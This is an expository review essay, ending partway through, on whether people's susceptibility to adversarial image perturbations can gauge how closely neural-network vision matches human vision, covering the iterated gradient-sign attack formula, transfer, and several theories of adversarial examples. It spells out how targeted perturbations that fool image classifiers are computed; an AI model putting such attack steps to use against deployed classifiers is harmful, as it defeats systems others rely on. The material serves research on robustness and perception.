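# Human susceptibility to adversarial images as a test of how closely machine vision matches human vision

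## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A neural network trained to recognise objects correctly labels a photograph of a vase of flowers as a vase. A very slight change to the photograph's colours makes the network label it a cat, with high confidence, though people still see a vase. The change is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image, computed from a network, that alters the network's classification. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a post on Google DeepMind's website, uses this example to explain an experiment on people.

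The experimenters made two altered copies of a photograph of a vase. A network classified one copy as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants saw both and had to choose which was more cat-like. Neither looked anything like a cat, and participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. If the alterations did not affect human vision, people would pick the "cat" copy half the time. They picked it slightly more often, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The perceptual bias is the rate at which people choose the image that matches the network's classification, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

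Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind reported the experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They also suggested that if image changes computed using a neural network sway people too, people's responses might indicate how closely the network's vision matches human vision.

### Computing a perturbation

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A colour picture 256 pixels on a side has 196,608 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A small change to one of these numbers slightly changes the probability of "cat". The gradient gives the rate of that change for every number in the image. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, computes the whole gradient in one pass, so anyone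 who has the network can work out how to change each pixel to raise or lower the probability.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. That search was slow. A shortcut came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who ignored the size of each entry in the gradient, kept only its sign, and moved every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the move in small steps, and the Google experiments on people used this repeated version:

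$$X_0 = X, \qquad X_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big( X_i + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}( \nabla_{X_i} \log P(y \mid X_i) ) \big)$$

Here X is the original image, Xᵢ is the altered image after i steps, and y is the class the attacker wants, such as cat. P(y | Xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to y for the image Xᵢ, and ∇ is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the pixels. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, the clip function resets it to the nearest allowed value.

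For example, a pixel might start with a red value of 120, with a step size of 1 and a budget of 2. If more red makes the network rate the picture as more cat-like, the value rises to 121, then 122. A third step would raise it to 123, which is over the budget, so clipping returns it to 122. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the next step lowers the value. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and took 20 steps for a budget of 16.

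The formula describes a targeted perturbation, which pushes the network towards a chosen wrong class. An untargeted perturbation only pushes it away from the right class, and the computation is the same except that the attacker raises the probability of "anything but a vase". For machines, the choice between the two is partly a matter of taste. Kurakin and colleagues preferred targeted attacks because untargeted attacks on a network with a thousand classes often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The choice matters much more with people, because an untargeted perturbation should only make the vase look less like a vase, which almost any damage to a picture could do. A perturbation aimed at "cat" should make it look more like a cat, an effect that plain damage would not produce.

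Goodfellow and colleagues explained how a change of 2 levels out of 255 can fool a classifier by considering the simplest possible one, a weighted sum of the pixels. If each of n pixel values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect is therefore proportional to the number of values, even though none moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its effect grows only with the square root of n. For our 196,608 values that square root is about 443, so if the weights are of similar size, the aligned change has several hundred times the effect of a typical random one. Deep networks aren't weighted sums, so extending the explanation to them relies on the hypothesis that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The success of the one-step shortcut is decent evidence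 for this hypothesis, as is a comparison Szegedy and colleagues made on handwritten digits. A network still got 51% of the digits right when random noise left them hardly readable, while computed perturbations with a small fraction of that magnitude reduced networks' accuracy to zero.

Budgets come in two common forms. An L∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, as in the formula above. An L2 budget caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. Moving every value in our image by 2 levels gives an L2 length of about 887. An L2 budget of 887 would also allow four pixels to go from black to white while the rest stayed the same, but an L∞ budget of 2 levels would not. Neither norm measures what a person can notice, which makes it hard to compare the effects of two perturbations on people fairly.

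The last idea is transfer, the effect of a perturbation on a system that was not used to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in their original work on adversarial images. Perturbations computed on one small digit-reading network made a second network, with half as many units per layer, misclassify 20.3% of the images, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. They also found transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images, so memorised quirks of a shared training set cannot explain it.

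Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, reported that untargeted perturbations, which aim for any wrong answer, transfer easily between large networks. Targeted perturbations, which aim for a particular wrong answer, almost never produced that answer in a second network when computed with the methods of the time. They transferred more often when computed against several networks at once, because a change that makes all of them answer "cat" is more likely to make another network answer "cat" too.

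No one can take the gradient of a human being, so a perturbation meant for people has to be computed on networks and then transfer to people. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used the ensemble method and, for their main experiments with unlimited viewing time, averaged the scores of six networks. They merged the fine categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, into familiar ones, so that "dog" covered 120 breeds. They also rotated, rescaled and shifted the image at random during the computation so that the perturbation would keep its effect across different screens and viewing distances. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions is unlikely to affect a person looking at a monitor. Some patterns do keep their effect when the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that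 a large fraction still fooled the network.

### Two ways of comparing a network with a person

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems encode the same inputs in corresponding ways. A representation here is the internal state that an input produces, such as the activity of a network layer or a patch of visual cortex. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) found that the idea had a dozen names across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and that each field was reinventing what another already had.

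Networks are hard to compare with brains because their parts do not correspond one-to-one. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) avoids this problem by comparing relations between images instead of the activity patterns themselves. Researchers show the network a set of images, record the pattern of activity for each, and compute how different the patterns are for every pair. A common measure is one minus the correlation, which is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites, according to MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge. The results fill a table with a row and a column for every image, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. Researchers make a second table from brain recordings in the same way, then correlate the two. The tables agree if, for example, cat and dog produce similar patterns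 within each system and truck produces a very different one, regardless of how individual units and neurons respond.

Researchers still use the method routinely. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) applies it to human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and people's similarity judgments, ranking the entries of each table and correlating the ranks. The comparison fits no parameters to the biological data, so a good score can't come from flexible fitting. But the tables cover only the images chosen for them. A network could order ordinary photographs of cats, dogs and trucks just as people do and still respond bizarrely to tiny changes in every one of them. A measure based on adversarial perturbations would test responses to such changes, which is probably the best reason to want one.

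The other approach treats both systems as black boxes and compares what they do. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two systems can make the same number of mistakes on entirely different images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore tested whether people and networks fail on the same images more often than chance predicts. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of images by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If this actually happens on 91% of images, halfway between chance and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. On line drawings, and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency between people and the study's sixteen standard networks was close to zero. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with other people.

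Newer work also separates how accurate a model is from how closely it matches people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests models on silhouettes and reports both their accuracy and how often they give the answer most people give, right or wrong. Models that scored higher on one measure did not always score higher on the other.

Human susceptibility is how far a perturbation computed on a network shifts people's judgments in the direction it shifts the network. It is a behavioural measure, and behaviour is weaker evidence about representation than it seems. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, so similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but don't prove one. A shared response to a perturbation therefore doesn't establish a shared representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that when behaviour differs, the cause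 may lie in the representations or in the step that turns a representation into an answer, so a missing response doesn't show where the two systems differ.

### What the researchers proposed

Veerabadran and colleagues make the proposal in part of one sentence near the end of the discussion in their paper, published in *Nature Communications* on 15 August 2023. They describe using human susceptibility to adversarial perturbations "as a diagnostic of that alignment", meaning the alignment of human and machine representations, as an interesting topic for future research. In the same sentence, they also suggest exploring further techniques for bringing the two kinds of representation closer together.

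Elsayed and Mozer, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea in the DeepMind post of 2 January 2024. They wrote that measuring human susceptibility "could help judge that alignment for a variety of computer vision architectures". This goes a little further than the paper, because judging a variety of architectures requires a measure that can distinguish between them.

Neither text gives a scoring rule. They do not specify a budget, a standard set of images or target classes, a formula for turning people's choices into a network's score, or a threshold above which a network would count as aligned. These omissions are understandable in a closing remark about future work, but anyone who says human susceptibility measures alignment has to say which measurement they mean, and there are at least three candidates.

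One claim, about direction, is that the perturbation sways people towards the answer it elicits from the network. Any perceptual bias reliably above 50% supports this, and the 2023 experiments found one. This shows that some of what the network responds to also affects people's perception. But the test gives only a yes or no, and with enough trials a bias of 50.5% would pass. If most networks pass, the test can't rank them.

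A more demanding reading is that the perturbation sways people as much as it sways a network. The attacked network responds strongly by construction, so a fairer comparison is with a network the attacker did not use. At the smallest perturbation budget, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, against 85.3% for such a network. This gap does not by itself show that the representations differ. Some of it comes from inattentive participants, whose answers drift back to 50%. More importantly, the picture still contains a large and obvious vase. A person and a network might pick up the same faint trace of cat but give it very different weight against the vase, and a measure of strength alone can't distinguish that from the person not picking it up at all.

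The proposal in the DeepMind post depends on comparing networks and treating the one whose perturbations sway people more as better aligned with human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues tried a version of this with two families of architecture, and people favoured the images from one of them. The proposal leaves open two problems with using this as a general method. First, the experimenter has to decide what to hold equal. They could give both networks the same ε, or let each perturbation grow until it changes its own network's output by the same amount. Under the second option, a network whose output is hard to change would get larger, more visible perturbations, so the two options could easily produce different rankings. The second problem is the difficulty that Liu and colleagues found with targets. If perturbations computed on a single network seldom make even other networks choose the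 target label, their failure to sway people may be weak evidence about human vision in particular. Attacking an ensemble helps with transfer, but the result then applies to the ensemble as a whole, and it's unclear how much each member contributed.

### Why robust accuracy is a different quantity

A network that resists adversarial perturbations does not necessarily see as people do. The standard measure of that resistance is robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a perturbation budget. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), for instance, measures it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that together can expose networks that seem robust only because their gradients are hidden. The procedure compares the network's answers with the dataset's labels and does not test any people.

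None of the three readings reduces to robust accuracy. A network can have very poor robust accuracy while its perturbations still nudge people in the predicted direction. The reading based on strength overlaps most with robust accuracy, since people barely respond when perturbations are tiny, and a network that matched them would barely respond either. Even so, two systems can be equally resistant to perturbations overall but respond to quite different ones. Ranking networks by how much their perturbations sway people also differs from ranking them by how well they resist attack, because the first ranking depends on how the perturbations look to people.

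At larger budgets the two goals can conflict. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on networks produce images that also fool people, so the label used for scoring no longer matches what people see. A network that copied human vision perfectly, including its mistakes, would therefore lose robust accuracy on those images.

In practice, too, classifiers can resist adversarial images without categorizing images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, collected people's judgments on images built to make pairs of highly robust classifiers disagree. They then tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. Those classifiers matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched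 one another 81.3% of the time.

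## Theory: why a perturbation made for a network might sway a person

A perturbation computed on a network can sway a person only if some of what changes the network's answer also changes the person's. A simple model, in which the network and the person both add up weighted pixel values, shows how the size of the effect depends on that overlap and what an experiment on people can and can't reveal about the overlap.

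### A linear toy model

Suppose a network scores how cat-like an image x is with a weighted sum, wₘ·x, where wₘ is the list of weights. Suppose a person does the same with different weights, wₕ. An attacker who knows wₘ, and may change the image by a total L2 length of ε, does best by moving it in the direction of wₘ:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{w_m}{|w_m|}$$

The network's score rises by ε|wₘ|, where |wₘ| is the length of the list of weights. The person's score changes by

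$$w_h\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{w_h\cdot w_m}{|w_m|} = \epsilon\,|w_h|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in the space of all images. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the network's weights are (3, 4), the person's are (2, 0), and the perturbation can have a length of at most 1. The perturbation that most raises the network's score is (0.6, 0.8), which adds 5 to that score and 1.2 to the person's. For a second network with weights (4, 3), it is (0.8, 0.6), which adds 1.6 to the person's score.

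Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same formula for transfer with a second classifier in place of the person. They showed that the cosine equals the effect of the transferred attack divided by the effect of the best possible attack on the target. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a direct test on small digit-reading networks, with eight pairs trained to have parallel gradients and eight pairs trained to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

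The formula supports ranking networks by their effect on people. It does not depend on the length of the network's weights, so if the images, the budget and the observers stay the same, only the cosine differs between networks. In the example, the shifts of 1.2 and 1.6 have the same ratio as the cosines, 0.6 and 0.8.

This is also a reason to give networks equal perturbation budgets rather than require each perturbation to change its own network's score by the same amount k. With equal score changes, the person's shift is k|wₕ|cos θ/|wₘ|, so a network could produce a large shift just by having small weights.

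The Google experiments used an L∞ budget, for which the best perturbation is ε times the sign of each of the network's weights. The relevant angle is then between the person's weights and that pattern of signs. Two networks whose weights had the same signs but very different sizes would produce identical perturbations, so the experiments couldn't distinguish them.

An absolute score is much harder to get than a ranking. To turn a person's shift into a cosine, experimenters have to divide it by ε|wₕ|, the largest shift that any perturbation of that size could cause in that person. They can measure the response along any direction they choose, but to find the direction that produces the largest shift, they would need the person's gradient, which they can't obtain.

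Experiments on people record choices, not scores. If a person's comparison of two pictures fluctuates randomly from trial to trial, a 52% choice rate corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations of that fluctuation. A more erratic person with the same weights would have a choice rate closer to 50%. This is one reason not to treat the gap between people's choice rate and a network's as a measure of alignment. Another is that Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, even when only machines are involved.

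A null result is ambiguous for the same reason. A person with weights (4, −3) is as sensitive as the network with weights (3, 4), but the network's perturbation would not move that person's score. It would barely move the score of a person with weights (0.02, 0) either, although the cosine between those weights and the network's is 0.6. The experimenter would see no effect in either case. Showing the same people perturbations from several networks helps, because if one network's perturbations sway them and another's of equal size do not, insensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

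Features that people respond to and a network ignores can also lower the network's score, but the score doesn't identify those features. Suppose a person's weights are (1, 1), one network's are (1, 0) and another's are (0, 1). Both networks have a cosine of 0.71 with the person but 0 with each other. Each network's perturbation leaves one of the two pixels unchanged, so it never tests the person's sensitivity to that pixel.

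### How large a cosine to expect

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, which gives about 0.003. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of five ImageNet networks. The gradients are almost orthogonal, as they said, but these cosines are still roughly 4 to 16 times the typical chance value. They are also averages over many images, and chance cosines would mostly have cancelled out in the averaging because they are as often negative as positive.

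If two networks are equally sensitive and their cosine is 0.02, a perturbation made for the first must be about 50 times as long as one made for the second to affect the second equally. The transfer results roughly fit this. Untargeted perturbations that changed pixel values by about 1.2 to 1.6 levels (root mean square) made the attacked network misclassify every image, while the other networks still classified 84% to 100% correctly. At about 23 levels, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%.

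If a person resembled another network, a perturbation of 2 levels should have a very small effect. A forced choice between two nearly identical pictures suits this problem because it can detect a shift far too small to change what anyone thinks the picture shows.

The toy model also explains why attacking an ensemble helps. Suppose six networks have equally long weight lists at right angles to one another, and each has the same small cosine with the person's list. The average of the six lists then has a cosine with the person's that is √6 (about 2.4) times as large, because the part they share with the person adds up while the rest partly cancels.

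### Where the linear model fails

In a real network, the gradient takes the place of a linear model's fixed weights, but it differs from image to image and changes as the perturbation grows. Demontis and colleagues expect the linear approximation to hold for small enough perturbations, or for larger ones if the classifier's response curves only slightly.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) describes one way that transfer can fail. After the first few steps of an iterated attack, the gradients of the attacked network and the target network may grow steadily less alike, so later steps could add much to the effect on the attacked network and little to the effect on other networks or people. Liu and colleagues found that moving an image in the direction that should have made the network more confident of the right answer caused misclassification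 sooner than moving it in a random direction. They attributed this to the gradient changing direction as the distortion grew.

People may depart from linearity in different ways than networks do. A visual system might ignore changes below some threshold, or respond less and less as changes grow. In either case, the ranking of two networks could depend on the perturbation budget. The formula is best taken as a description of small effects near a particular image, which is the range that the most interesting experiments on people tested.

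### Fragile patterns in natural images

The toy model doesn't explain why a person's weights should point even slightly in the same direction as a network's. The answer depends on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers still have no consensus on this (Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*).

Perhaps the best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

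$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the class in natural images, but a small change to the image can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network learns these along with features such as ears and tails.

Their main experiment used the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each image until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. A dog with a faint perturbation, for example, carries the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

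The new network classified 63.3% of normal photographs correctly when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier. In a stricter test, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would misclassify normal photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%. This result is more convincing because, with random labels, a little information from the robust features can leak into the training set.

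The same idea explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features affects them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images and found that perturbations transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from those images.

The implications for people are less clear. The paper describes non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, which suggests a cosine near zero, but its definition refers to an attacker's budget, not to human vision. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that people miss these features because of limited acuity or an inability to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. It also raises the question of whether people would use the features if they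 could recognise them. A visual system that developed among natural images would benefit from using any predictive pattern it could detect. On that view, perturbations should sway people to the extent that people can see their patterns.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with meaningful ones, as a scrap of fur texture might be with a cat, while others respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the object. Changing the entangled patterns could plausibly sway a person, but changing the artefacts should not. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute their results to a shared sensitivity to subtle higher-order statistics of natural images, which fits most easily with the entangled patterns.

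The mathematical part of Ilyas and colleagues' paper connects directly with the cosine. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two pixel values. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. They are equally informative, since each average lies one standard deviation from zero. The best classifier weights each value by its average for cats divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. An attacker therefore puts almost all of the allowed change into the second value, where a shift of only 0.2 takes the average for cats to the average for dogs.

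In this model, adversarial training works roughly like adding variance to every pixel value. Adding 0.1 to both variances brings both weights to about 0.91. If a person's weights followed the plain difference between the average cat and the average dog, the cosine between the network's weights and that person's would rise from 0.20 to 0.77. Nobody knows whether people's weights follow that difference, but the example gives a reason to expect perturbations from adversarially trained networks to look more meaningful.

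### Perturbations that exploit one network's quirks

Fragile features don't explain every adversarial perturbation, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate perturbations that change predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one trained network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They counted a perturbation as a bug if it fooled the original but hardly changed the copies' average output.

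Bugs were common among tiny perturbations and nearly absent among larger ones. With a limit of 1 level out of 255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed the output of retrained copies by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. With a limit of 8 levels, only 0.2% did. A perturbation that barely affects a retrained copy of the network is unlikely to affect a person, so a null result with very small perturbations from a single network may reveal nothing about human vision.

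Simple changes to an image also usually undo bugs. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made perturbations that would not transfer, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the images. The attacked network returned to the original label about 86% of the time. The Google experimenters used an ensemble and random image shifts, which should have removed most perturbations of this kind.

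Another explanation is that adversarial vulnerability comes from how networks store information. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then can't all lie at right angles, so activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small artificial networks that attacks exploit this interference, and that the transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged. Correlations in the training data shape this arrangement, so similar data tend to produce similar weaknesses. They present superposition as sufficient to cause the vulnerability, but not necessary.

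If this is right, a perturbation would sway a person only if the brain had packed its features in a similar way to the network. The same 52% result would then be evidence about how the two systems store information, whereas on Ilyas and colleagues' account it would be evidence about which patterns both have learned to use. Asking people to choose between two pictures can't distinguish between these explanations.

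### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that small adversarial perturbations are just what one should expect from a classifier that makes some mistakes on noisy images. Take an image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error to the clean image lies at a distance of

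$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, lies much further away, at 5.54. So a classifier that makes only occasional mistakes on visibly noisy pictures must have errors more than twenty times closer to the clean one. Real networks mostly followed this relationship, although an adversarially trained digit-reading network resisted small perturbations without improving on noise.

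A related result for noisy images does not assume linearity. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy images, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an image it misclassifies. This theorem is about the geometry of noise, so it applies to any classifier, including a person.

If a person misclassifies 1% of 224-pixel images when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the theorem implies that for half of these noisy images, some change averaging about 0.3 levels out of 255 per pixel value would be enough to cause a mistake. Ford and colleagues tested no people, however, and the theorem assumes that a person always gets a given image right or always gets it wrong. Many human mistakes come from lapses of attention, and the same person might get the same picture right a minute later. Only the images that a person reliably gets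 wrong should therefore count towards μ, which could be much lower than 1%.

Even if people have nearby errors, the theorem gives no reason for a network's perturbation to lead to them. Veerabadran and colleagues note that human adversarial examples may be inevitable, but that people need not share them with networks. In the toy model, the argument concerns how far away the errors are and does not constrain the cosine between human and machine. A shared bias in people therefore needs a further explanation, such as similar experience of natural images.

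### The range of images a network accepts

A more recent explanation starts from how many strange images a network will accept as a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images it assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\,\}$$

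D is the number of pixel values, and the confidence threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. To sample from the set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in, say, "cat" passes the threshold. They then measure how widely the samples spread, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all the others, the ratio is 10. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

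For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, it was about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring images. On ImageNet, the figure was over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a network trained to pair images with text, matched as wide a range of images to a string of gibberish as to "a photo of a bedroom".

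Salvatore and colleagues argue that this high dimension causes adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills much of the space, so a picture of a dog is bound to be close to the network's "cat" set. They predicted that networks whose sets had lower dimensions would be more robust, and tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension fell, and the sets for "cat" and the other classes lay further from random starting points. The correlation is more impressive because the networks weren't trained to reduce the dimension, but it doesn't establish that high dimension causes adversarial examples. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but those from a few low-dimensional classes in the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs and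 deer.

On this account, an ordinary network's perturbation should seldom fool a person, because the perturbed image falls within the vast set of images that the network assigns to the target class but people don't. Perturbations from more robust networks should fool people more often. People could still show a slight bias in a forced choice, since a perturbation can make a vase slightly more cat-like without bringing it anywhere near the images they would call cats. But the account doesn't predict how large that bias should be.

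Salvatore and colleagues' comparison with people is uneven. They searched for any image the network would classify as a cat, but measured the human side only on photographs from the datasets. Those photographs are a small part of what a person would confidently call a cat, which also includes drawings, cartoons, silhouettes, cats in odd colours and photographs covered in noise.

Noise alone can greatly increase the participation ratio. If CIFAR-10 photographs have a ratio of 10, adding independent noise to each pixel value raises it to about 40 when the noise has the same variance as the photographs. With four times the variance, the ratio reaches about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. An experiment would have to establish whether people could still confidently recognise thumbnails under that much noise, and drawings would add further directions. The search also starts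 from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so the samples may keep much of that noise. A fair comparison would start people from noise as well, and they might stop at a noisy picture of a cat.

These caveats don't change the conclusion that ordinary networks are misaligned with people. A ratio of 3,060 means that the samples are almost pure noise, and people don't confidently see cats in pure noise. The claim that even the most robust networks remain "exponentially misaligned" with people is much less secure, because it compares 250 with 10, and the true human figure could be well above 10.

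Two sets of images can also have the same dimension but vary in different directions. Both could have 20 dimensions without sharing a single image. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the networks' sets with those of natural photographs and found that, even for the most robust networks, they matched only slightly better than chance. A network could therefore reach a human-like dimension and still accept the wrong images. Researchers can examine this possibility more directly with model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activity in a network layer as another image, whatever they look like to people.

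## Early experiments on people, and the dispute over them

The theories suggest that some of the image features that influence a network also influence people, but they don't predict how much the two overlap. Researchers began to measure this overlap in 2018. One group found that perturbations made people misidentify animals and vegetables slightly more often. Another found that people could often guess which label a machine had given to a pattern that looked meaningless. A third group then argued that this agreement between people and machines was mostly guesswork, because much of it disappeared when people had different labels to choose from.

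### Brief glimpses of perturbed photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), computed targeted perturbations using an ensemble of ten networks. They added a layer in front of each network that blurred the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when someone looks at the centre of a picture. They set the blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail too fine for people to see. The perturbation budget was 32 levels out of 255, sixteen times the smallest budget in the 2023 experiments. People can notice a change of this size, but with enough time they should still recognise the object.

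The 38 participants sat in a dim room, 61 cm from the screen. In each session they sorted photographs using one pair of categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that masked it. The participant then pressed one of two buttons. People make mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up as a change in accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues also expected the short exposure to limit feedback within the brain, which would make human vision more like the networks in the study, where information flows in only one direction.

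As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its size and general texture but broke its alignment with the object. The aligned perturbations fooled two networks outside the ensemble 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones hardly ever changed those networks' answers.

People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues reported the same data again in 2023 as their first experiment, giving a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase. That interval is probably a little too narrow. The statistical test has 91 degrees of freedom but only 38 people took part, so it counts many of them two or three times, once for each pair of categories they saw.

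A bigger problem is that the extra errors may not come from anything dog-like in the perturbation. With only two buttons, anyone who fails to recognise a cat has a good chance of pressing "dog". A perturbation that breaks up the outline of the cat's ears and muzzle will therefore raise errors even if it contains nothing dog-like. The same perturbation turned upside down won't have this effect, because it damages a less important part of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues themselves noticed that some perturbations disrupted the edges of objects.

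Veerabadran and colleagues checked this with 50 people recruited online, who sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the aligned perturbations and 8.9% with the control. They concluded that some of the original effect might come from obscured parts of the image. I doubt this design could settle the matter, since a perturbation that added convincing dog features would produce the same result. But the 4.6-point gap is within the range found for brief viewing, so the short exposure may have mattered less than the 2018 paper's title suggests.

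Another part of the 2018 experiment is better evidence that perturbations push people towards a particular answer. Participants saw, for example, an airplane perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog", and had to choose between those two answers. Because an airplane has no cat features, the perturbation cannot make people choose "dog" by hiding them. People chose the targeted animal or vegetable more than half the time in all three pairs. The bias was largest for spiders and snakes, and people also answered fastest for that pair, as one would expect if the perturbation made them more confident.

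However, each pixel here could change by up to 40 levels. With changes that large, someone might notice a snake-like squiggle across the wing and reasonably press "snake" without having any impression of seeing a snake. The dispute over the next study centred on this kind of reasoning.

### Guessing what a machine saw

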